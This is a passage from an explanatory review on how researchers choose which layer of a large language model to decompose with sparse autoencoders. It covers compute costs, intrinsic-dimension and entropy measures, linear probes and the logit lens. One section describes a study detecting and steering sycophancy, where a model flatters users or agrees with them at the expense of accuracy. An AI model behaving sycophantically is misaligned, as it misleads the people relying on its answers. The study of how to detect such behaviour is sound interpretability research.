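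Not everyone chose a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trained SAEs on six models, including gpt-oss and Gemma 4 26B, at layers 20, 25 or 30. These are all multiples of five, which would be unlikely if they came from a fine-grained search.

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of layers and the same width, but the SAEs for Llama 3.1 are at layer 40 and Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 is at layer 50. Comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth, because almost everything else differs too. The layer-40 SAEs have 32,768 latents and were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, while Goodfire's has about twice as many latents and was trained on chat data.

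### The cost of covering every layer

Activation storage alone makes it difficult to decompose every layer of a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, which would otherwise be the obvious choice when nobody knows which layer is best. At 16 KB each, the activations for a billion tokens would fill about 16 TB at one layer and about 1.3 PB at all 80.

Eighty dictionaries of the size of Goodfire's would also have more parameters than the model they describe:

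65,536 × 8,192 × 2 × 80 ≈ 86 billion

A developer can avoid storing the activations by training on them as the model produces them. But then all 80 dictionaries have to be in memory together, or the model has to run again for each group of layers. Adam, a common training algorithm, needs about four numbers per parameter: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, all 80 dictionaries would need about 1.4 TB of memory.

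The computing cost grows more slowly than the number of layers, because one run of the model yields activations at every depth. As a rough rule, running a network takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. Per token, this gives:

| | Running the model | Training the SAEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 50 only | 90 billion | 6 billion | 96 billion |
| All 80 layers | 140 billion | 515 billion | 655 billion |

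With one dictionary, nearly all the computation goes into running the model, so adding a second or third layer takes little more. Covering all 80 layers takes only about seven times as much computation as covering layer 50 alone. The computation needed for 80 dictionaries therefore doesn't explain why a developer would publish only one.

Other work grows in proportion to the number of layers. Eighty dictionaries would have 5.2 million latents to label. Each dictionary might also need its own sparsity setting, because activations can differ in size between layers of the same model. The reconstruction term grows with the square of that size, while the penalty grows only in proportion to it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* needed a far larger penalty for gpt-oss, whose activations are about 34 times larger.

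Templeton and colleagues were much more pessimistic, and thought that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model had taken. The estimates above are compatible with this. Training Llama 3.3 70B took about 420 billion operations per token, and training 80 dictionaries takes roughly one and a half times as much per token. Training that many is practical only because SAEs learn from far fewer tokens than the model did. Finding rare features would take more tokens and much wider dictionaries. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and one that wide on a stream of 8,192 dimensions would have 550 billion parameters at a single layer.

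The Qwen Team has shown that modestly sized dictionaries at every layer are feasible for models of up to 35 billion parameters. For Qwen3.5-27B, *Qwen-Scope* includes two sets of dictionaries, one with 50 active latents per token and the other with 100. Each set has a dictionary of 81,920 latents at each of the 64 layers, which adds up to about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model has. Across all seven models, the listed layers and settings give a total of 544 dictionaries.

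The user now has to choose the layer. For example, the Qwen Team's method for comparing benchmarks by the latents they activate starts from an SAE "at a chosen layer". Users can also compare layers using SAEs trained by the same method, which Goodfire's release alone doesn't allow.

Training a single dictionary and applying it to every layer works badly, though it would take less compute than training one for each layer. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to other layers.

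| Layer | Share of variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 30% |
| 8 (trained here) | 14% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 10 | 138% |

A share above 100% means that always guessing the average activation would have been more accurate. The latents also behaved differently. One that was active on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 was active on 84–99% at layer 10, so a label written for layer 8 would be useless there. Each block of an 80-layer model probably changes the stream by a smaller share, so the layer-50 dictionary may work at more of the neighbouring layers. That would be easy to measure, but until someone does, its results at layer 50 can't be used to predict how it would perform at layer 40.

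### Choice by availability

Most researchers who use SAEs do not train them, so they choose among the layers for which someone else has already trained one. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. They say they used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B because they knew of no public SAE for any other layer.

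They added that middle-to-late layers are generally known to hold abstract and behavioural information. One of the works they cite for this is Goodfire's post on its 8B SAE, so their case for using Goodfire's layer rests partly on Goodfire's own judgement.

Bohacek and colleagues then checked the choice of layer. They had generated replies at seven levels, from openly rejecting the user's view to extreme flattery. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each of 11 layers between 5 and 29 to tell rejecting, neutral and sycophantic replies apart. The probes used the raw activations, so they needed no SAE.

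| Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95.3% |
| 9 | 96.6% |
| 13 | 97.3% |
| 15 | 97.3% |
| 17 | 95.2% |
| 19 | 95.2% |
| 21 | 95.9% |
| 23 | 95.2% |
| 25 | 94.5% |
| 27 | 95.2% |
| 29 | 95.9% |

They describe layer 19 as near the peak, but six of the other ten layers scored higher, including layer 5. The differences are too small to rank the layers. Accuracy at layer 19 had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the five data splits, about twice the gap between layer 19's score and the best score.

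The task was also very easy. The most sycophantic replies address the user with strings of titles such as "Supreme Sovereign" and "Goddess", which a probe could probably recognise from the vocabulary alone. Every layer scored around 95%, so the test gives little evidence about where the model represents sycophancy as a behaviour. It shows that layer 19 was not a bad place to detect these replies, but not whether another layer would have been better for steering or would have given a better SAE.

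Other public SAEs existed for this family of models. One set, Llama Scope, covers all 32 layers of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no chat training (*SteerRM*, 2026). Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, applied its layer-15 SAE to the chat version and used the latents to steer the emotions in the model's writing. Using the base model's SAEs this way is a compromise, since Goodfire had found that SAEs trained on models without chat training transferred less well to chat. Still, it would have let Bohacek and colleagues try their method at layer 15, one of the two best layers in their test.

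Precedent also influences the choice of layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) used layer 8 of GPT-2 small "in line with" Gao and colleagues, who chose it mainly because the last layer had looked worse. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also used layer 8, partly because Neuronpedia's catalogue of that layer's latents is among the most thorough for GPT-2 small. Its SAE works on the input to layer 8, which is one block earlier than the output.

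These decisions are sensible for a single study, because good labels save a lot of work, but together they make a layer look better supported than it is. Ten papers might find useful latents at layer 8 and none at layer 5 only because nobody looked at layer 5.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives a second reason, and this one concerns the model. The paper studies sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the attention heads that copy the right name to the output are in the later layers, so the residual stream should contain the candidate names by layer 8. This is a better argument than a general preference for the middle layers, because it follows from what the model does in this task. A similar argument is hard to make for Llama 3.3 70B, because researchers have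 traced far fewer of its mechanisms in such detail.

Developers without that kind of knowledge can try several layers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) recommends selecting the layer using held-out data, meaning examples set aside for the purpose. The paper had SAEs for all eight layers of its own small model, but for Llama 3.1 8B it used Goodfire's SAE at layer 19, so there were no other layers to choose from.

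## How the geometry of activations changes with depth

Developers could choose a layer with less guesswork if they could measure something useful at every layer before training any SAE. Several groups have treated the activations at each layer as a cloud of points and measured its shape, which requires no labels or dictionary. They agree that something changes in the middle layers of most language models, but disagree about what changes and where the change ends.

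### Intrinsic dimension

A crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. Similarly, activations of 8,192 numbers may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent directions in which it varies locally.

A common way to estimate it is TwoNN, which *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (r1) and its second-nearest neighbour (r2):

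μ = r2 / r1

The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. If the density of points is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r2. The chance that it lies within r2/m of the centre is therefore (1/m)^d, which gives:

P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

In high dimensions most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so both neighbours are at almost the same distance and μ is close to 1. The value of d that best fits N observed ratios is:

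d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

There is also a shortcut. Half of the ratios exceed the median, so d = log 2 / log μ, where μ is the median ratio. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes this short form. Here is a made-up example with five points:

| Point | r1 | r2 | μ | log μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
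| B | 50 | 51 | 1.02 | 0.020 |
| C | 25 | 26 | 1.04 | 0.039 |
| D | 50 | 53 | 1.06 | 0.058 |
| E | 25 | 28 | 1.12 | 0.113 |

The logarithms add up to 0.241, so the full formula gives 5 / 0.241, or about 21 dimensions. The shortcut gives 0.693 / 0.039, or about 18. They differ because five points are far too few for a precise estimate. The standard error is roughly d/√N, which is about 9 with five points and would be about 0.2 with 10,000.

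### Sampling and noise

A large sample reduces random error in the dimension estimate, but it doesn't remove bias. Noise usually makes the estimate too high because it adds a little variation in every direction. In the same way, a sheet of paper has some thickness, and points in it that are closer together than that thickness seem to fill three dimensions. At larger distances, the surface bends and the density of points changes, so the formula no longer holds.

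Collecting more data brings nearest neighbours closer together only slowly. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes about a million (2^20) times as many points.

The usual remedy is to measure at several distances and look for a range where the estimate hardly changes. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) does this by discarding part of the data, which moves the remaining neighbours further apart, and ends up using a quarter of the points. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces an alternative called Gride, which keeps all the points but uses more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th. Gride is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN, but it needs the density to be constant over a larger region.

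### Why dimensions are not features

Intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the activations vary in locally, so a high value does not necessarily mean a large number of features. Suppose that only one of the red, green and blue directions from the earlier example is ever present at a time, and that its strength varies. The activations then lie on three straight lines that start at the same point. Around almost any activation, the cloud varies in one direction, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but an SAE needs three latents. With a hundred colors, it would need a hundred latents, and the intrinsic dimension would still be 1.

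Intrinsic dimension also doesn't depend on features being directions. If we bent the plane smoothly, the lines would become curves and an SAE could no longer describe each color with one direction, but the intrinsic dimension would stay the same.

A peak in intrinsic dimension therefore does not show that the directions at that depth are interpretable. It also does not show that the model uses them, because activations can vary in ways that no later layer responds to. This is the main limit on using geometry to choose a layer for an SAE.

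### The first studies of depth

Valeriani and colleagues first measured intrinsic dimension in ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, and Image GPT, which generates images pixel by pixel. In both, intrinsic dimension rose steeply in roughly the first third of the layers and then fell. In the largest protein model, which has 3 billion parameters, it peaked at about 32, dropped to between 5 and 7 for a long stretch, and rose again near the output. In the two larger image models, it peaked at 28 and 32, fell to 22 at about 40% depth, and later had a second, shallower peak.

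They also checked how often an activation's nearest neighbours had the same label, such as the same class of image. Agreement was highest just after the first peak. In the protein models it was about 80% on the long low stretch, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. They concluded that a user could find the best layer without any labels by looking for a local minimum in intrinsic dimension after the first peak.

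In an appendix, Valeriani and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 70B, with sentences labelled by sentiment. The profile had three peaks and two minima. Neighbouring sentences shared a sentiment label most often at the first minimum, at 30% depth, or about layer 24 of 80. By this rule, the best layer is about half as deep as Goodfire's layer 50.

The rule is not well established for language models, which weakens that objection. The test was preliminary and used one dataset and one fairly simple property, sentiment. The second minimum also makes the rule ambiguous, because a user without labels couldn't tell which of the two to pick.

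### The high-dimensional phase in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues followed with a larger study of language models, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). They measured OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. All five have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and none had chat training. The researchers took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and represented each sequence by its last token's activation. They used Gride, mostly with k around 32, and halving or doubling k made little difference.

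In four of the models, intrinsic dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In OPT the peak was later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, usually lower than the first but equally high in OLMo. Even at its highest, intrinsic dimension was in the tens, a tiny fraction of 4,096.

The peak seems to depend on what the model has learned. It was absent in untrained models, and shuffling the words of the text kept intrinsic dimension low at every layer. The peak also appeared in a smaller and a larger version of Pythia, with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters.

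To test transfer, Cheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier at every layer to detect toxic comments and another to tell positive from negative film reviews. Accuracy levelled off within the peak and stayed high in later layers. The peak therefore contains the earliest layers that work well for these tasks, but a developer who wants to classify texts can use later layers with about the same accuracy.

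Models with an earlier peak were also better at predicting the next token. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction loss was 0.65 (p = 0.01). A higher peak also went with a lower loss, but the evidence was weaker (correlation −0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation uses 15 points, from five models on three text collections. Points from the same model are not independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The correlations compare whole models, so they don't show which layer of a given model to choose.

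Cheng and colleagues associate meaning with the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues associate it with the minimum that follows. Cheng and colleagues suggest that part of this difference may come from the methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a sequence and looked at nearest neighbours. A trained classifier can pick out one informative direction among thousands, but neighbours share a label only if the property affects a large part of the distance between activations. Both findings could therefore be correct if a classifier can detect a property during the peak, but the property dominates the distances only later, when other variation has shrunk.

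Because their results are correlations, Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or constrain the layers' dimension. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found another correlation, that layers with higher intrinsic dimension were better at predicting people's brain responses to language. They also found that the first phase of processing takes up fewer layers as training continues. If this holds for larger models, the peak in a heavily trained model such as Llama 3.3 70B might end earlier than in the models above.

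Later work has repeated the basic finding. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) used TwoNN on 100-word sequences and found a peak in the middle layers of every model it tested, plus a late peak in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the highest intrinsic dimension was between about 19 and 22 in all six models, though their widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38 for widths up to 4,096. It also found that better-performing Llama models had a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer. This is compatible with a higher peak in the middle layers, but it means a high intrinsic dimension is not a sign of quality at every depth.

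### Entropy and invariance

Other researchers describe the middle layers as compressed, which sounds like the opposite of a peak in dimension. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured compression with matrix-based entropy. This method takes the vectors of all tokens in a prompt and finds a set of perpendicular directions that accounts for as much of their squared length as possible with as few directions as possible. If p_j is the share of the total squared length along direction j, then:

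entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions. For 100 vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, every share is 1/100, the entropy is 4.6 and the effective number is 100. If all the vectors pointed the same way, the entropy would be 0 and the effective number 1.

In Pythia, the entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. Skean and colleagues compared versions with up to a billion parameters, and the dip was deeper in the larger ones.

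Entropy can fall where intrinsic dimension rises because the two measures are computed on different sets of activations. Cheng and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension from small neighbourhoods among the last tokens of thousands of texts. Entropy compares the tokens within one prompt and depends on how their activations are distributed overall, including the length of each vector. The tokens within a prompt could therefore line up more closely with one another while prompts come to differ from each other along more dimensions.

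Skean and colleagues also measured invariance, or how little a layer's output changes when the input changes in unimportant ways. They made two damaged copies of each text by splitting words and adding typos, so that "lazy dog" became "l azy dog" in one copy and "la_k dog" in the other. They used three scores to measure whether the two copies were closer to each other than to other texts. They also measured curvature, the average angle by which the path of activations turns from token to token.

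They compared these measures with performance on 32 embedding tasks, in which a single vector represents a whole text, for example to group similar articles or find duplicate questions. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the advantage somewhat, though probably not enough to explain an average improvement of 16%.

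Across the layers of Pythia 410M, all the measures were strongly related to task performance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because neighbouring layers are similar, so the model provides only a few independent observations. Also, any two quantities that change in the middle layers and change back at the end will be related.

Some models do not follow this pattern. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, had high entropy throughout, and Mamba, which does not use attention, had much flatter curves than Pythia. Their middle layers still beat their last layers on the embedding tasks, so middle layers can have this advantage without a strong dip in entropy. Four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues tested got steadily better towards the last layer. The fifth, AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, did best in its middle layers.

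Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training models to predict the next token. Mamba is trained this way too, so the objective can't be the whole explanation.

Further training can also change the profile. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5. So profiles from models without chat training may not apply exactly to Llama 3.3 70B, which has had a lot of it.

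### How one token can distort the entropy

Many models place a special token at the start of every text, and its vector can become hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that they force the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest share p₁ then satisfies:

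p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

If we add a first token of length 100 at right angles to the 100 perpendicular unit vectors from before, M is 10,000 and R is 100, so 99% of the total squared length is in one direction. The entropy drops from 4.6 to 0.10 and the effective number of directions drops from 100 to 1.1, though the original 100 vectors are still just as varied.

This is close to what happens in real models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 mathematics problems and found that the entropy fell at the layers where the first token's vector suddenly grew. To test the cause, they removed the first MLP's update to that token in Llama 3 8B. The vector then stayed similar in length to the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in several stages, and they had to remove all of them to prevent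 the drop in entropy.

Pythia 410M is also one of the models in which Skean and colleagues found the dip, which they interpreted as the model filtering out unimportant detail. The ablations suggest that most of the dip comes from the length of one token's activation vector, which indicates little about how much information the other tokens carry. Anyone who uses entropy to choose a layer should repeat the measurement without the first token to see whether the dip remains.

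Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the compression is useful. They propose that models mix information between tokens in the first 20% of layers, compress it between 20% and 85% depth, and refine it in the remaining layers to predict the next token. They repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger models and found the best scores between 25% and 75% depth, 10–20% higher than in early and late layers. The best embeddings and the low entropy occur at similar depths, but that alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

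Massive activations should affect intrinsic dimension less, at least when each text contributes only its last token. They can be a serious problem when researchers average over all tokens. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the first token contributes 50 to the average of a 20-token sentence and 47.6 to that of a 21-token sentence. That gap of 2.4 is larger than any difference the other tokens could make, so a sentence's nearest neighbours would be sentences with the same number of tokens. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens, but they took the vectors after a normalisation step that brings them to similar lengths, which should prevent most of this problem.

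### Similarity between layers and between models

If two layers arrange texts in the same way, choosing between them may not matter much. Valeriani and colleagues measured how many of an activation's nearest neighbours stay the same from one layer to the next. In the first 40% of the protein models' layers, only about half stayed the same. After that, the larger models kept over 90% per layer. Still, if each layer replaced 10% of the neighbours at random, only about 35% would remain after ten layers.

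Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour at layer A and looked up how that neighbour ranks at layer B, where rank 1 is the closest:

imbalance from A to B = 2 × average rank at B / number of texts

A value near 0 means that neighbours at A are also neighbours at B, and a value near 1 means that A carries no information about B. They treated values up to 0.1 as low. With 10,000 texts, a value of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour at A has an average rank of 500 at B, so it is typically among the closest 5% there.

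By this measure, layers within the intrinsic-dimension peak predicted the input layer poorly, which suggests that they no longer arrange texts by surface form. They also predicted fewer of the later layers than layers outside the peak did. But they predicted the peak layers of other models well, even though different groups had trained those models. Peak layers in Pythia and OPT, which had the highest intrinsic dimensions, predicted the peak layers of other models better than those layers predicted them.

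*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found comparable matches between newer models. A text had similar nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and also at layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model. Its nearest neighbours could be completely different at early and late layers of the same model. The paper does not establish why the models agree, and acknowledges that the shared properties may be superficial.

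These pairs also show that relative depth can be a loose guide to which layers correspond. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so layers 30 and 40 are both at about 95% depth, but layers 10 and 20 are at 31% and 48%, a gap equivalent to 13 layers in an 80-layer model. The match may hold over a range of layers, so 48% isn't necessarily the exact counterpart of 31%.

Two layers can have high similarity and still need different dictionaries. If a block rotated the whole residual stream, all distances between activations would stay the same and every activation would keep its neighbours, but the directions in a dictionary trained before that block would be wrong after it.

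### Where layer 50 would fall

The table applies the main results to layer 50 of 80, at 62.5% depth.

| Study | Largest language model measured | Finding by relative depth | Position of layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | First peak in intrinsic dimension ends by 30% | Well past the first peak |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pythia 12B | Peak from about 20% to 62.5% in four models, and from 53% to 72% in OPT | At the end of the peak, or inside it if the model resembles OPT |
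| Skean and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Best embeddings often near 50% | Somewhat past the middle |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | GPT OSS 120B | Low entropy from 20% to 85%, best embeddings from 25% to 75% | Inside both ranges |

The 2025 and 2026 replications don't locate the peak precisely enough to tell whether it includes layer 50, at 62.5% depth. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* also used models at most half as wide as Llama 3.3 70B.

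Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the model closest to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of layers and the same width. On a single mathematics problem, they again found that the first token's activation had a large norm and that entropy was low. But the range of layers where they report this is wide and would also include layers 20 and 65, so it isn't a reason to prefer layer 50 over most of the alternatives.

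The two most relevant studies of intrinsic dimension give different results. Llama 2 70B is the same size as Llama 3.3 70B, but its first peak in intrinsic dimension ends far earlier than layer 50. Llama 3 8B is smaller but more closely related to Llama 3.3 70B, and its peak ends at about the same relative depth as layer 50. Cheng and colleagues define the end of a peak by convention, as the point after the maximum where the curve's descent stops getting steeper, so a difference of a layer or two means little.

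Measuring Llama 3.3 70B directly would be fairly easy. The last-token activations of 10,000 sequences at all 80 layers would take up only about 13 GB. The measurements would show where the peak ends in this model, but a developer would still have to train SAEs inside and outside the peak to find out whether the peak matters for SAEs.

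## What can be read from each depth

Geometric measurements describe the shape of a layer's activations but not the information in them. To find out what information a layer holds, researchers try to read a known property, such as a city's location or the next word, from its activations, and repeat the test at other layers. In most such tests on large models, the readout works best from about the middle layer onwards. A successful readout does not prove that the model uses the information.

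### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a property from an activation x by giving each number in x a weight and adding up the results. For a quantity such as latitude:

prediction = w · x + b

For a yes-or-no property, the probe turns the same sum into a probability:

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The probe's weights w form a direction in activation space, as an SAE latent's weights do. To train a probe, however, a researcher has to name the property in advance and supply labelled examples. The researcher then trains a separate probe at each layer without changing the language model.

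A probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights, so it can perfectly fit any labels for 8,000 linearly independent activations, even random labels. Only its scores on new examples are therefore evidence that it works. Researchers usually also penalise large weights to limit overfitting.

Even good scores on new examples can mislead if the examples are badly chosen. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with a probe meant to detect politicians. If all the examples are names of people, the probe can't distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may detect people in general.

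"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes limited to a few MLP neurons, sometimes just one. Many neurons in early layers fired on a large number of unrelated phrases, and the model represented a phrase such as "social security" through a combination of them. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond only to one kind of context, such as Python code. The models' weights also suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

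This was an early reason to look for recognisable features in the middle layers. It is a weaker reason for placing an SAE there, because SAEs are meant to separate features that are in superposition.

### Places and dates in Llama 2 70B

For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 70B, which has the same number of layers and the same width as Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and trained linear probes on it to predict where a place is or when an event happened. They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 hidden units.

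The score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. The table gives the results at 60% depth.

| Names | Number | Predicted property | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.864 | 0.869 |
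| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one, which supports the assumption behind SAEs that models represent features as directions. Scores rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark drew their world map from activations at layer 50, the same layer number that Goodfire later chose, but many other layers would have produced a similar map because scores had already levelled off.

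Part of the map could also come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model has one direction for places in France and another for places in Norway, but none for latitude. A probe can give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Norwegian one a weight of 65. It will then place both Marseille and Lille at 46 degrees north, although they are at about 43 and 51, and still score well on a map of the world.

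To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. The error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference (11.5% and 11.9%). In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, which is close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider the results weak evidence that the model itself represents position, but acknowledge that a finer hierarchy of regions could also explain them.

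Putting ten random tokens before a name lowered the scores more than expected, but asking the model for the location or date made little difference. A low score at some layer may therefore reflect the prompt rather than the depth.

### Text classification in newer models

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using newer but smaller models in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each text and trained probes for 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. At each layer they compared eight vectors, including the residual stream after the block and the normalised vector that enters the MLP.

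The table shows average accuracy for the largest model of each family.

| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | MLP input, 60% depth | Best layer and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

Across all nine models, using the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer improved accuracy by an average of only 0.5 points, and in the smallest Llama model it lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Using the normalised MLP input at 60% depth improved accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over the last layer's residual stream.

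Normalisation mostly rescales a vector, so it can't add much information. The advantage may come from averaging over tokens, because normalisation stops tokens with very long vectors from dominating the average. If so, normalisation would matter less for an SAE, which works on one token at a time.

For the MLP input, the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and close to 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. In an 80-layer Llama model, 50% would be layer 40. But in Llama 3 8B, using 60% depth instead of the best depth lost only half a point. Odonnat and colleagues picked the best layer after seeing the test scores, which slightly exaggerates the benefit of choosing carefully.

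### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, but the model already has an output matrix, U, that turns its normalised final vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step early, to an activation x from an intermediate layer:

probabilities = softmax(U · norm(x))

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values add up to 1. The lens needs no training and gives a list of likely next words at any depth.

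The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at an intermediate layer as at the final layer. If later layers rotate the vector, the lens may produce nonsense from an informative activation, or a plausible word unrelated to what the model represents.

It also misses anything that doesn't affect the scores. In a made-up example with three dimensions and two words, leaving out normalisation, the output vector for the English word "flower" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for its Chinese translation is (0, 1, 0). An activation of (2, 1, 5) gives scores of 2 and 1, or probabilities of 73% and 27%. The third number contributes 25 of the activation's squared length of 30, but changing it from 5 to −5 would leave both probabilities the same.

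### From English to Chinese in Llama 2 70B

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to test whether Llama 2 handles other languages by way of English. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the two words' probabilities directly at every layer.

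The pattern was similar for all three model sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. For translation into Chinese, the 70B model goes through three phases:

| Layers | Relative depth | Entropy of the predicted word | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Up to 50% | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 51–88% | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | 89–100% | Low | Chinese |

Entropy here measures how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Fourteen bits corresponds to an even spread over about 16,000 of the 32,000 tokens, and one or two bits to an even spread over two or four tokens.

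Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a form that happens to be closer to English words than to Chinese ones, because about 90% of the training text was English. They are cautious about concluding that the model translates into English first, since the lens uses only a small part of the activation. They measured how closely activations line up with tokens' output vectors, on a scale where 100% is the typical value for a token's own vector. The result stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%.

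Layer 50 is in the English-dominated phase, where the model seems to represent a meaning but not yet a word in the target language. This would make it a sensible layer in which to look for abstract features. But the phase covers 30 layers, and the prompts are simple tasks with one-word answers. Llama 3.3 70B also has different training data and a larger vocabulary, so its phases may begin at other layers.

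The third phase fits OpenAI's reason for avoiding the last layers of GPT-4. OpenAI chose a layer equivalent to about layer 66 of Llama 2 70B, just before that model begins to turn concepts into specific words.

The logit lens recovers almost nothing from the first 40 layers, yet Gurnee and Tegmark's probes got steadily better at locating places over those same layers. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a layer can contain information the logit lens doesn't reveal.

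### The Jacobian lens

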